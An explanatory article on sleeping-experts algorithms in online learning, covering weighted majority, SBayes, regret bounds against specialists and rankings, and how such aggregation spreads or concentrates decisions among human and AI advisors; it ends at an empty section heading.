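# Sleeping experts: learning which advisors to trust in which domain, and whether that spreads influence

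## Advisors who answer only some questions

Sleeping experts are advisors who answer some questions and abstain on others. The name comes from online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to make predictions one at a time and adjust after each outcome. Some of its algorithms combine the answers of many advisors, decide how much to trust each one, and are judged against each advisor only on the questions that advisor answered. An advisor can be any source of predictions or recommendations, such as a physician, a weather model or an AI system. The technical literature calls all advisors "experts", competent or not, and also calls sleeping experts "specialists".

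These algorithms bear on how widely influence is spread among advisors. An institution that ranks all its advisors, human and AI, on one scale of competence and always follows the top one lets that advisor decide everything. Trusting each advisor only where it has a good record might spread the decisions more widely, but the institution might still end up following the same advisor in one domain after another.

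### Predicting with advice

*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) explains the basic set-up with a daily rain forecast. Each morning, every advisor on a fixed panel gives a probability of rain between 0 and 1. An algorithm, person or institution, called the aggregator, then combines these forecasts or picks one of them to give its own. Once the day's weather is known, the advisors and the aggregator each take a loss equal to the distance between their forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 0.7 incurs a loss of 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it does not. Each day is one round, and losses add up across rounds. In the basic version, the aggregator sees every advisor's loss, including the losses of those it ignored. In a harder version, called "bandit feedback", it sees only the loss of the advisor it followed.

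The theory makes no assumptions about the weather or the quality of the panel. An opponent could even pick the outcomes to make the aggregator perform badly. No method can guarantee accuracy under these conditions, so the goal is to do well relative to a benchmark. Regret is the aggregator's total loss minus the benchmark's total loss over the same rounds. The usual benchmark is the single advisor with the lowest total loss at the end. If every advisor on the panel is bad, low regret therefore means only doing about as well as the best of them.

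The standard way to keep regret low is the multiplicative weights update. Its simplest form, for yes-or-no questions, is Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's Weighted Majority algorithm. Avrim Blum's *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* describes how it works. Every advisor starts with a weight of 1. The aggregator gives the answer whose supporters have the larger total weight. Once the outcome is known, it halves the weight of each advisor who was wrong and leaves the other weights unchanged.

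Suppose there are three advisors, A, B and C. On the first day A predicts rain and the other two predict a dry day, so the aggregator predicts dry by two votes to one. It rains, and the weights become 1, ½ and ½. On the second day A predicts dry and the others predict rain. The weights tie at 1 against 1, and the rule breaks ties in favour of "yes", so the aggregator predicts rain. The day stays dry, and the weights become 1, ¼ and ¼. From the third day A outvotes B and C combined. The aggregator has made two mistakes and A none, so its regret against A is 2.

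The number of mistakes the aggregator can make is bounded on any sequence. Whenever the aggregator errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong answer, so halving the weight of the advisors who gave it removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes by the aggregator, the total weight of n advisors is therefore at most n × (3/4)^M. An advisor with m mistakes still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and the total cannot be smaller than that. Therefore, M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n). With a thousand advisors, the best of whom errs 20 times, the aggregator errs at most 72 times. Making the panel a thousand times larger would add only about 24 to that limit, because the limit grows with the logarithm of the panel's size.

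A factor of 2.41 is still large, and an aggregator that picks its advisor by a predictable rule cannot reduce regret to a negligible share of the rounds. Orabona (2019) explains why in *Online Learning*. Suppose there are two advisors, and in every round an opponent gives a loss of 1 to the one the aggregator is about to follow and 0 to the other. After T rounds the aggregator has lost T, while the better advisor has lost at most T/2. The aggregator can avoid this by drawing the advisor at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, so that the opponent cannot know the choice in advance. After every round it multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss), where η, the learning rate, controls how sharply a loss reduces the weight. If no loss exceeds 1 and η is set to suit the number of rounds, the aggregator's expected regret against the best of d advisors is at most √(2T ln d). For ten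 advisors and 10,000 rounds that is about 215, or roughly 0.02 per round, and the average shrinks as the number of rounds grows. Little improvement on this is possible, because Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that, for large panels and long sequences, the best achievable worst case is about half of this bound.

### When no advisor is always awake

So far every advisor has made a prediction in every round. *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) drops that requirement. The paper calls an advisor "awake" in rounds when the advisor makes a prediction and "asleep" in the others. It calls the older set-up, where every advisor always predicts, the "insomniac" framework.

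The main example is sorting news articles into categories such as politics, weather and sports by the words they contain. The vocabulary is about 100,000 words, and most words matter only in the few articles that contain them, so each word or combination of words can serve as a specialist. The specialist for "goalkeeper", for example, is awake only when an article contains that word, and then it votes for a category. The aggregator consults and updates only the specialists that are awake, which keeps the computation small even with a huge vocabulary.

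*Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms* (Blum, 1997), the journal version of Blum's 1995 conference paper, introduced the specialist model. Its system predicted the place, length and time of a professor's appointments. By the last of 1,685 appointments, the largest version had accumulated 59,731 specialists, but no more than 561 of them answered on any one appointment.

The best single advisor doesn't work as a benchmark for panels like these. Freund and colleagues point out that there may be no advisor who is awake in every round, and then there is no total loss to compare with. Suppose one advisor answers only the 60 medical questions in a set and another answers only the 40 legal ones. Neither has a total loss over all 100. If silence counted as a loss of zero, the "best" advisor might be someone who answered a single easy question and no others. Counting silence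 as an error would penalize advisors for staying out of matters they know nothing about.

The usual fix is to change which rounds are compared. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) sets the goal that the learner do as well as each advisor on the steps that advisor chose. Per-advisor regret is then the aggregator's loss minus the advisor's loss, summed over only the rounds in which the advisor was awake. Suppose the medical advisor errs on 6 of its 60 questions and the legal advisor on 4 of its 40, while the aggregator errs on 8 of the medical questions and 5 of the legal ones. The aggregator's regret is 2 against the medical advisor and 1 against the legal advisor. A modest change to the multiplicative update keeps all such regrets low at once. Orabona notes that the same definition covers advisors who are temporarily unavailable and panels that gain new members.

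In this set-up, an advisor can be awake without being competent. In the formal game of Freund and colleagues, the opponent chooses which specialists wake in each round. An advisor who speaks confidently on everything is awake all the time, and the aggregator has to learn from the losses where that advisor's answers are useful.

### A ranking, an overall record, or a record for each context

A context, or domain, is a set of questions within which an aggregator assesses trust separately, such as the medical questions above. Contexts may overlap: a question about a hospital's liability is both medical and legal. An invented panel shows what difference they make. Three advisors each answer 100 yes-or-no questions in each of three domains, with these percentages correct:

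| | Medicine | Law | Weather | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor A | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Advisor B | 95 | 70 | 70 | 78 |
| Advisor C | 70 | 95 | 70 | 78 |

An aggregator that uses one overall ranking always follows the top advisor, A, and makes 45 mistakes in 300 questions. If it had a correct ranking for each domain, it would follow B on medicine, C on law and A on weather, and make 25 mistakes.

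Weighting the advisors by their overall record gives A nearly all the weight over a long run, though the others always keep some. By the end of the 300 questions, A has made 45 mistakes and B and C have made 65 each. Under the halving rule, those 20 extra mistakes leave A with about a million times the weight of either rival. B's excellent record in medicine doesn't prevent this, because it is averaged with B's results in other domains. A smaller penalty per mistake slows the shift, but A still ends up with nearly all the weight as long as the gap in total mistakes keeps growing.

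Keeping a separate record for each context prevents this averaging, and the specialist model provides a way to do it. *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019) deals with predictions about people who belong to different groups, where good performance on the whole population can hide poor performance on one group. The paper makes a copy of every advisor for every group, which is awake only for members of that group, and a further copy of each advisor that is awake for everyone. Three advisors and two groups therefore yield nine sleeping experts, each with its own weight, and a person who belongs to both groups wakes all nine. The advisors do not have to abstain themselves, because the aggregator can restrict each copy to a context.

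### How far decisions spread

To tell whether any of these methods concentrates influence, one needs a measure. An advisor's decision share is the fraction of all decisions that it settles. The effective number of advisors is one divided by the sum of the squared decision shares:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If one of three advisors decides every question, the shares are 1, 0 and 0, their squares add up to 1, and the effective number is 1. With three equal shares, each square is 1/9, the sum is 1/3, and the effective number is 3. The rain example ended with weights of 1, ¼ and ¼. If the aggregator kept drawing advisors at random in proportion to those weights, their shares would be about 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, for an effective number of 2. In the invented panel, following the overall ranking gives an effective number of 1, and following the leader in each domain gives 3. The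 second result depends on the scores in the table. If A had scored 96 in every column, an aggregator keeping separate records for each domain would have picked A every time, and the effective number would have stayed at 1.

The measure treats all decisions as equally important, so an advisor who settles only the few that matter most will look minor. It also counts two advisors who always agree as two separate advisors.

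Dispersal might matter for accuracy as well as for power. The classic reason is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that several judges vote on a yes-or-no question, that each is right more often than not, and that their errors are independent. Their errors then tend to cancel in the majority vote. Three judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time produce a correct majority about 78 per cent of the time, and eleven of them about 92 per cent. A single decider loses this gain. But the conditions are demanding. Judges who share a blind spot err together, and if each is right less than half the time, the majority does worse than any of them. Large differences in skill can also remove the benefit. In the invented panel, a simple majority of A, B and C on medical questions would be right about 94 per cent of the time if their errors were independent,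 slightly less often than B alone. A high effective number does not bring the jury's advantage by itself either. If B settles all the medical questions and C all the legal ones, B's mistakes stay out of law, but each question still has one decider, and no other vote can correct B when B is wrong about medicine.

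## How an algorithm learns which specialists to trust

The invented panel came with a table of scores, but an aggregator usually starts without one. It has to learn whom to trust from outcomes as they arrive, while the specialists giving advice change from round to round. The basic method is SBayes, which Freund and colleagues adapted from an older forecasting algorithm, Bayes, to handle advisors who may abstain.

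SBayes handles probability forecasts of yes-or-no events and scores them by log loss. If an advisor gives probability x to the outcome that occurs, its loss is −ln x. A forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 either way. An advisor that gives probability 0 to something that then happens has an infinite loss.

### One round of SBayes

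Every specialist has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In each round the aggregator takes four steps:

1. It divides the weight of each awake specialist by the total weight of those awake, so that their shares add up to 1.
2. It forecasts the average of their forecasts, using these shares.
3. Once it knows the outcome, it multiplies the weight of each awake specialist by x/ŷ, where x is the probability that the specialist gave to that outcome and ŷ is the probability that the aggregator gave to it.
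4. It leaves the weights of the sleeping specialists unchanged.

Suppose three specialists, X, Y and Z, start with a weight of 1/3 each. Only X and Y are awake, and they forecast an event with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4. Each has a share of one half, so the aggregator forecasts 0.6. If the event happens, the aggregator multiplies X's weight by 0.8/0.6 and Y's by 0.4/0.6, so X gains weight and Y loses it. If the event does not happen, it multiplies them by 0.2/0.4 and 0.6/0.4.

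| | Weight before | Forecast | Weight after, if the event happens | Weight after, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.444 | 0.167 |
| Y | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.222 | 0.500 |
| Z | 0.333 | asleep | 0.333 | 0.333 |

In both cases X and Y together still hold two thirds of the weight. An update never changes the total weight of the awake specialists, because the aggregator's forecast is the weighted average of their forecasts. Weight moves only among them, from those that did worse than the aggregator to those that did better.

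Suppose the event happened and Y and Z are awake in the next round. Their weights of 0.222 and 0.333 give them shares of 40 and 60 per cent respectively. Z now counts for more than Y, even though Z has never made a forecast, because Y has done worse than the aggregator.

### Why the regret stays below ln N

Freund and colleagues prove their bound by tracking how far the weights are from a target. Take any fixed list of target weights u that add up to 1, and let p be the current weights. The relative entropy between them is

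RE(u‖p) = Σᵢ uᵢ ln(uᵢ / pᵢ)

It is zero if p equals u and positive otherwise, so it behaves like a distance to the target. The aggregator does not use the target, which appears only in the proof.

If p′ are the weights after a round, the distance has fallen by

RE(u‖p) − RE(u‖p′) = Σᵢ uᵢ ln(p′ᵢ / pᵢ)

A sleeper's weight does not change, so its term is ln 1 = 0. An awake specialist's weight changes by the factor x/ŷ, so its term is ln(x/ŷ) = (−ln ŷ) − (−ln x), the aggregator's loss minus the specialist's loss. The distance therefore falls by the sum of these loss differences over the awake specialists, each multiplied by the specialist's target weight.

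Now add up all the rounds. The falls sum to the initial distance minus the final one. Since the final distance cannot be negative, the sum is at most RE(u‖p₁), where p₁ are the starting weights. If the target puts all its weight on one specialist, the summed loss differences are the aggregator's regret against that specialist over its awake rounds. The initial distance is then ln(1/p₁ᵢ), which equals ln N when N specialists start with equal weights. So for each specialist:

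regret over its awake rounds ≤ ln N

The worked round can serve as a check. With the target on X, the distance starts at ln 3, or 1.099, and falls to ln(1/0.444), or 0.811. The fall of 0.288 equals the aggregator's loss of 0.511 minus X's loss of 0.223.

The same calculation shows that, with N specialists and equal starting weights, a specialist's weight at any time is e^(regret)/N, where regret is the aggregator's regret against that specialist so far. The more a specialist has outdone the aggregator while awake, the more it counts from then on. A weight can never exceed 1, which again shows that the regret can never exceed ln N.

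For 1,000 specialists the limit is about 6.9, however long the sequence. Over 10,000 awake rounds, that is less than 0.001 per round. The guarantee is much weaker for a specialist who rarely wakes. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 loses 0.69 per round, so it would stay within 6.9 of any specialist awake fewer than ten times without learning anything. An aggregator with good reason to trust a specialist from the outset can give that specialist a larger starting weight. A starting weight of 0.1 lowers the specialist's limit to ln 10, or 2.3, but slightly raises the limits for the others.

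Blum's earlier analysis of specialists, as Freund and colleagues describe it, assumed that some specialists were infallible and that at least one of these was awake in every round. In return for this strong assumption, Blum's bound did not depend on the total number of specialists. The SBayes bound does not need the assumption and holds for any sequence of outcomes and any pattern of waking.

### Teams, and advisors whose quality changes

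The target weights can also describe a team of k specialists, exactly one of whom is awake in each round, by giving each a weight of 1/k. The proof then shows that the aggregator's total loss over all rounds exceeds the team's by at most k ln(N/k). If the team were the medical and legal advisors from the first section, on a panel of 1,000, the limit would be 2 × ln 500, or about 12.4.

Freund and colleagues use specialists to handle advisors who are best at different times. For each advisor and each stretch of rounds, they create a specialist who repeats that advisor's forecasts during the stretch and sleeps outside it. If one advisor is best for a while, then another, then a third, a team of three specialists represents that sequence. With k stretches and T rounds, the extra loss is at most about k ln(N/k) + 2k ln T, plus smaller terms. The aggregator does not need k or T in advance. Although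 there are infinitely many specialists, the algorithm can add up the weights of all those who copy the same advisor, so it stores only one running total per advisor.

*MetaCURL* (Marin Moreno, Brégère and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to control problems in a changing environment, such as deciding when household water heaters should switch on. Its algorithm starts new copies of a learning method in every episode and treats each copy as a specialist that was asleep until then. Copies started after the environment changes have no outdated data, so the algorithm can quickly shift weight to them.

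### Converting ordinary algorithms

SBayes is one instance of a general recipe. Freund and colleagues consider algorithms that keep a weight for each advisor and have one rule for forecasting and another for updating the weights. To allow for specialists that sleep through a round, the aggregator rescales the weights of the awake specialists to add up to 1 and applies the forecasting rule to them. After the outcome, it applies the updating rule to the same weights, then rescales them to restore their total from before the round. The sleeping specialists' weights don't change.

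SBayes automatically preserves the total weight of the awake specialists, but other updates need the rescaling. Without it, a specialist could gain relative influence by staying asleep. Suppose two emergency physicians answer 40 hard cases and err on the same ten, while a third advisor sleeps through all of them. Under the halving rule, each physician's weight falls to 1/1,024 and the sleeper's stays at 1, so the sleeper would outvote both physicians the next time all three were awake. With rescaling, a case that both physicians get wrong leaves their weights unchanged. If only one of them errs, that physician loses weight to the other.

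The guarantee carries over if the proof for the ordinary algorithm rests on relative entropy. Such proofs show that in each round the distance to the target falls by at least a × (the aggregator's loss) − b × (the target's loss), for two positive constants a and b. In the specialist version the same inequality holds with the target restricted to those awake. For a single specialist, over its awake rounds, this gives

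aggregator's loss ≤ (b × specialist's loss + ln N) / a

For log loss both constants are 1, which gives the SBayes bound again. The recipe also covers square loss and absolute loss (the distance between forecast and outcome). For square loss, Freund and colleagues compare the algorithm's loss with the loss of a team's averaged forecast, instead of the average of its members' losses. This gives a stronger result, because the averaged forecast's loss is never higher than that average and is usually lower.

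### Treating a sleeper as if it agreed

Alexey Chernov and Vladimir Vovk gave a shorter method in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*. Their setting is broader than the specialist model because each advisor has its own loss function, which may change from round to round, and the aggregator must do well against each advisor under that advisor's loss function. For specialists, the method amounts to assuming that each sleeping advisor made the same forecast as the aggregator. Every advisor then has a forecast, so an ordinary algorithm can run on the full panel.

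Marin Moreno and colleagues give a short argument for why this works even though the aggregator's forecast and the sleepers' forecasts depend on each other. The aggregator first averages the awake specialists' forecasts, then assigns that average to every sleeper. Adding forecasts equal to the average does not change it. In the worked round, X and Y average 0.6, Z receives 0.6, and the average of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 is still 0.6.

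The ordinary algorithm limits its regret against each advisor over all rounds. In rounds when an advisor slept, its pretended loss equals the aggregator's loss, so those rounds add nothing to the regret. The ordinary regret on the completed panel is therefore exactly the per-advisor regret on the real panel, which counts only the rounds when the advisor was awake.

Applying the trick to the Bayes algorithm gives SBayes. Z's pretended forecast equals the aggregator's, so Z's weight is multiplied by 0.6/0.6 and stays at 1/3. Z therefore enters the next round with the weight it would have if it had forecast exactly as well as the aggregator. The same happens to an advisor who stays silent on hard questions, which matters when advisors use silence to gain influence.

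Kalnishkan (2014) points out in *Sleeping Experts in On-line Prediction* that a new advisor can join at any time. The aggregator can treat the advisor as having slept, and so as having agreed with the aggregator, in every earlier round, and can then calculate its starting weight from the aggregator's own past losses. An institution can therefore add a new AI model to its panel without starting again or guessing what weight the model would have had.

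The trick also works for algorithms whose proofs do not use relative entropy. In Orabona's version, the learning algorithm receives each awake advisor's loss minus the aggregator's loss, and zero for each sleeping advisor. Any method for online problems with linear losses and non-negative weights can then serve as the learning algorithm, and its regret bound becomes a regret bound for specialists.

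### Limits that depend on how often an advisor speaks

The constant limit of ln N depends on the loss function. If the event happens, the earlier forecasts of 0.8 and 0.4 have an average log loss of 0.57, while the combined forecast of 0.6 has a log loss of only 0.51. Under absolute loss, the two forecasts have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, and the combined forecast has a loss of 0.4, exactly their average. Without this gain from averaging, the aggregator needs a learning rate, and the choice of rate involves a trade-off.

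If the aggregator answers a yes-or-no question at random, saying yes with the probability it forecasts, its chance of error equals the absolute loss of that forecast. With 1,000 specialists and a learning rate of 1, the bound of Freund and colleagues gives the aggregator at most 35 expected mistakes against a specialist who makes 20. With a rate of 0.1, the limit is 91. Against a specialist who makes 2,000 mistakes over many more rounds, the lower rate gives the smaller limit, 2,122 compared with 2,641, so a single learning rate for the whole panel cannot suit both specialists.

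The usual compromise sets the rate based on the total number of rounds, T. For losses between 0 and 1 where an averaged forecast never loses more than the forecasts do on average, Marin Moreno and colleagues cite a regret bound of √((T/2) ln N), half the one quoted earlier for drawing advisors at random. With the agreement trick, this bound holds against every specialist. It is about 1,858 for 1,000 specialists and a million rounds. That guarantees nothing for a specialist awake for only 1,000 of those rounds, since regret over 1,000 rounds cannot exceed 1,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the rarest specialists, whose knowledge the aggregator may most need in their own field.

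The remedy is to give each advisor its own learning rate. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, trace this approach to a 2007 paper by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour. In that paper, the regret against an advisor grows with the square root of the product of ln N and the advisor's loss over its awake rounds. This loss is at most the number of awake rounds, and it is close to zero for an advisor who is nearly always right.

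Setting the rates this way requires knowing each advisor's total loss in advance. Later work adjusts them along the way. In the version that Sun and colleagues analyse, an advisor's rate falls with the square root of its past awake rounds, so after 99 of them the rate is a tenth of a newcomer's. The aggregator can thus change its mind quickly about an advisor it has barely heard from and slowly about one with a long record. Its regret is at most

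5K × √(awake rounds) + √(ln N)

where K is about 3 for 1,000 advisors and a million rounds, and grows extremely slowly with both numbers.

For the specialist awake 1,000 times, this limit is about 476. That is a meaningful constraint but a loose one, at almost half a unit of loss per awake round. For an advisor awake in all million rounds, the limit is about 15,000, eight times the older one, and the older bound is lower for anyone awake more than roughly 15,000 times. These are proven worst-case limits, so an actual run may do much better. Unlike the older bound, the new one depends on an advisor's own activity, however long the rest of the sequence runs.

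### Partial confidence and time-selection functions

An advisor can be partly awake. In *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (2014), Pierre Gaillard, Gilles Stoltz and Tim van Erven let each advisor report a confidence between 0 and 1 in every round, with 0 for sleep. Each round counts toward the regret against an advisor in proportion to that confidence, and the advisor's influence on the forecast scales the same way. Suppose X, Y and Z have equal weights, X forecasts 0.8 with confidence 1, Y forecasts 0.4 with confidence 0.5, and Z sleeps. X then counts twice as much as Y, and the aggregator forecasts about 0.67.

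The agreement trick also works in this case. The aggregator assigns each advisor a blended loss of c times the advisor's own loss plus (1 − c) times the aggregator's, where c is the advisor's confidence. At a confidence of 0.5, the blended loss is the average of the two. Subtracting the blended loss from the aggregator's loss leaves c times the difference between the aggregator's loss and the advisor's, so the ordinary regret on the blended losses equals the confidence-weighted regret on the original losses.

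Time-selection functions, which Blum and Mansour used in 2007, separate the choice of rounds from the advisors. Each function gives every round a weight between 0 and 1. In the specialist model, each advisor has one such function, which describes when it is awake. With separate functions, an aggregator can compare itself with any advisor on any selection of rounds, including rounds the advisor would not have chosen. One function might select questions about children, and another might select questions from the past year. If the functions mark contexts, the aggregator makes one comparison for each pair of advisor and context.

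### Second-order bounds

The regret bounds so far depend on how often an advisor is awake or how much it loses. A second-order bound depends instead on how much the aggregator's losses differ from the advisor's. It grows with the square root of the sum of the squared differences over the rounds in which the advisor is awake, so rounds in which the two perform alike add almost nothing.

The algorithm of Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven multiplies an awake advisor's weight by 1 + η × (aggregator's loss − advisor's loss), where η is that advisor's own learning rate, which falls as the squared differences between the two losses add up. Sun and colleagues give an explicit version of the algorithm's regret bound. Suppose 1,000 advisors predict over 10,000 rounds, and the aggregator's loss never differs by more than 0.1 from that of one advisor who is always awake. The second-order bound, which depends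 on the squared differences, limits the regret against this advisor to about 166. The bound based on the number of awake rounds gives 1,472, although the regret cannot exceed 1,000 in this example (10,000 rounds × 0.1).

The bound is also tighter for advisors who are only partly confident. The difference for an advisor with confidence c is c times the ordinary difference, so its square is at most c². An advisor with a confidence of 0.1 in each of 10,000 rounds therefore adds at most 100 to the sum, the same maximum as an advisor who is fully awake for 100 rounds. A bound that depended only on the number of rounds would be the same for this advisor as for one who was fully confident in all 10,000.

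A second-order bound is most useful when one advisor is clearly the best in its field. Suppose that whenever this advisor is awake, its expected loss is at least δ lower than that of every other awake advisor, whatever happened before. If the aggregator gives a share q of its weight to the others, its expected extra loss in that round is at least δq, while the squared difference between its loss and the best advisor's is at most q², and so at most q. The expected sum of these squares is then at most R/δ, where R is the expected regret. If the bound limits R to a factor C times the square root of that sum, then R ≤ C√(R/δ), so R ≤ C²/δ. Apart from smaller terms and the slow growth of C, the regret stops increasing, because the aggregator's losses get closer to the best advisor's as it gives that advisor more weight.

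Sun and colleagues use this to learn predictors that must do well on many overlapping groups of people. Under a condition that includes clear gaps of this kind, the excess error on a group shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n observations, instead of 1/√n. The same algorithm keeps the slower rate for groups where the condition fails, without being given a list of those groups. They also prove that a clear gap on the group as a whole is not enough. The gap has to hold within each part into which the other groups divide it, since an advisor can be best on average and still be worse than a rival on a large part of the cases.

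### A guarantee relative to the panel

Like any limit on regret, these guarantees don't ensure accuracy if every advisor is poor. Suppose 1,000 specialists all forecast 0.9 in every round, for events that happen half the time. The aggregator also forecasts 0.9, so its regret against each of them is zero. But its average log loss is about 1.20, compared with 0.69 if it always answered 0.5.

Poor advisors are a particular danger in fields where few others speak. If only one specialist is awake, it holds all the awake weight and determines the forecast alone, even if past errors have cut its weight to a millionth. The aggregator's forecast then equals the specialist's, so x/ŷ is 1 and the weight stays the same whether the answer was right or wrong. An advisor with a field to itself can keep deciding every forecast there, however often it is wrong.

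A partial fix is to add an advisor who is always awake, for example one that always forecasts 0.5 or the average frequency of the event, so that every specialist has at least one rival. With the 0.5 forecaster added to the panel of 1,000, SBayes loses at most 0.69 per round plus 6.9 in total, even if all the other advisors are useless. If a specialist does worse than this baseline, weight moves to the baseline and the specialist no longer dominates the forecast in that field. The aggregator still cannot do much better than the baseline there until a competent advisor joins.

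The guarantee also applies only to total regret over all of an advisor's awake rounds. SBayes would give advisor B in the invented panel a single weight for all three domains. The aggregator can have low regret against B overall but high regret on the medical questions, as long as it does better than B in the other domains.

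## Comparing with one overall ranking or with each advisor separately

An alternative to per-advisor regret counts every round, regardless of which advisors are awake. *Regret bounds for sleeping experts and bandits* (Kleinberg, Niculescu-Mizil and Sharma, 2010) compares the aggregator with the strategy of always following the highest-ranked awake advisor in the best fixed ranking of all advisors.

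### The two benchmarks

Let ℓₜ be the aggregator's loss in round t, ℓₜ(i) the loss of advisor i, and Aₜ the set of advisors awake. The regret against advisor i is

per-advisor regret = Σ [ℓₜ − ℓₜ(i)], summed over the rounds in which i is awake

For a ranking σ, let σ(Aₜ) be the highest-ranked advisor awake in round t. Then

ranking regret = Σ ℓₜ − min over σ of Σ ℓₜ(σ(Aₜ)), summed over all rounds

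In the first section's example, the medical and legal advisors erred ten times in total and the aggregator 13 times. A ranking with these two at the top also errs ten times, whichever comes first, because only one of them is awake on any question. The aggregator's regret against that ranking is 3, the sum of its regrets of 2 and 1 against the two advisors. The same holds for any group of advisors of whom exactly one is awake in each round. When several advisors answer the same question, regret against a ranking may not equal the sum of the regrets against each advisor.

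### When a ranking is the right policy

Kleinberg and colleagues justify their benchmark by imagining that each advisor's payoff (one minus its loss) has a fixed average and that the aggregator knows all the averages. The best policy is then to rank the advisors by average payoff and follow the highest-ranked one awake, regardless of which advisors are awake or why.

If the aggregator does not know the averages, it can learn them with a method called follow-the-awake-leader. It records each advisor's average payoff over the rounds when that advisor was awake, and follows the awake advisor with the highest average. When an advisor wakes for the first time, the aggregator follows it once to start that advisor's record.

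To see why this works, suppose there are two advisors whose true averages differ by Δ. The aggregator picks the worse one only if at least one of the two records is off by Δ/2 or more. After n awake rounds, the chance that an advisor's record is off by that much in the worse advisor's favour is at most e^(−Δ²n/8). Over all n, these chances sum to at most 8/Δ² for each advisor. The aggregator therefore makes at most 16/Δ² wrong choices on average, each adding Δ to its regret, so its expected regret is at most 16/Δ. If one advisor is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent, Δ is 0.1 and the bound is 160.

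For a longer list, the bound is

ranking regret ≤ Σ 32/Δᵢ

where Δᵢ is the gap between the advisor in place i and the next one down. Five advisors spaced ten percentage points apart give a limit of 1,280, however many rounds follow. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, as long as the averages stay away from 0 and 1. The limit becomes very large when two advisors are nearly equal, but confusing them then costs little. A more general version of the bound treats gaps below a chosen ε as ties, at a cost of at most 2ε per round.

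Under bandit feedback, the aggregator must sometimes try advisors with poor records in case those records are misleading. The paper's algorithm for this case, AUER, adds a bonus of √(8 ln t / n) to each advisor's average, where n is the number of times the aggregator has followed that advisor. The regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For the same five advisors over a million rounds, the main term of the limit on regret is about 36,500. AUER remains in use, and *Online Packet Scheduling with Deadlines and Learning* (2026) calls it "a gold standard" for the problem.

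### When advisors answer outside their field

All of this assumes that an advisor's average payoff is the same for every question. Suppose a medical and a legal advisor both answer every question. Half the questions are medical and half are legal, and each advisor is always right in its own field and always wrong in the other. Both possible rankings are wrong on half the questions, so follow-the-awake-leader can have almost no ranking regret and still be wrong half the time.

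Per-advisor regret is no better in this case. Both advisors are always awake and each errs half the time, so an aggregator that also errs half the time has no regret against either. When every advisor is always awake, both benchmarks compare the aggregator with the best single advisor.

If each advisor abstains outside its field, exactly one is awake on every question, and both rankings are perfect. The aggregator can get the same result without the advisors' cooperation by copying each advisor once per domain, as in the first section. A ranking of the four copies makes no mistakes if it puts each advisor's copy for its own field at the top. When domains don't overlap, ranking the copies amounts to keeping a separate ranking for each domain.

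The invented panel of A, B and C shows the same effect with less extreme scores. If B answered only medical questions and C only legal ones, the ranking B, C, A would make 25 mistakes instead of 45, as few as a correct ranking for each domain. But B also answered questions outside medicine, and although it got 70 per cent of them right, A did better. A ranking that put B first because of its medical answers would have followed B on those questions too.

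A ranking therefore does harm only where an advisor answers questions that another awake advisor would answer better. This can happen even if no two advisors meet in more than one domain. Suppose X is better than Y on tax, Y is better than Z on pensions, and Z is better than X on insurance, with the third advisor silent each time. Any ranking puts at least one of these pairs in the wrong order. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) discusses a stronger benchmark that allows a separate choice for each set of awake advisors. It could pick the better advisor in all three of these domains, since the set reveals the domain, but it would not help with the medical and legal advisors who are both always awake. With N advisors, there can be up to 2ᴺ sets, or about a million for 20 advisors.

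### Low regret on one benchmark and high regret on the other

*One Arrow, Two Kills* (Gaillard, Saha and Dan, 2023) gives an example in which an aggregator has no per-advisor regret but large ranking regret. In a rescaled version of it, advisors 1, 2 and 3 err 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time. Advisors 1 and 2 are awake for the first 500 rounds, and advisors 2 and 3 for the next 500. The aggregator follows advisor 1 in the first half and advisor 3 in the second.

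| | Rounds 1–500 | Rounds 501–1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregator's expected errors | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Errors of advisor 2 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Errors of the ranking 1, 2, 3 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The learner's regret against each of the three advisors is zero, because its good choices in the first half cancel its bad ones in the second. Its ranking regret is 50 and would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. So no general method can turn a guarantee of low per-advisor regret into one of low ranking regret.

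Low ranking regret implies low per-advisor regret if each advisor's average payoff is fixed, because the highest-ranked advisor awake is then at least as good as any other awake. Gaillard and colleagues note that this fails when losses can depend on who is awake. Suppose K and W are awake for 100 rounds, in which K is always right and W always wrong. The medical and legal advisors are then both awake for 200 rounds, with 100 questions from each field. The best ranking makes 100 mistakes, all in the last 200 rounds. An aggregator that follows W in the first 100 rounds and the right specialist after that also makes 100 mistakes, so its ranking regret is zero, but its regret against K is 100.

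*Hardness of Online Sleeping Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Kale, Lee and Pál, 2015) therefore calls the two measures "generally incomparable", though per-advisor regret is usually smaller. Gaillard and colleagues propose a third measure, internal sleeping regret. For each pair of advisors i and j, it takes the rounds in which the aggregator followed i while j was awake, and computes how much less the aggregator would have lost by following j. In the table's example, the aggregator followed advisor 3 for 500 rounds while advisor 2 was awake, and lost 50 more than advisor 2 did. The measure shows this error because it does not mix those rounds with the earlier ones.

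Their algorithm keeps internal regret low for every pair, for any sequence of losses and any pattern of waking, even under bandit feedback. Low internal regret always keeps per-advisor regret low, and it also limits ranking regret if the losses in each round are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Their experiments suggest that it might also limit ranking regret for arbitrary losses when availability is random, but this is still an open question.

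### A ranking as an extreme mixture

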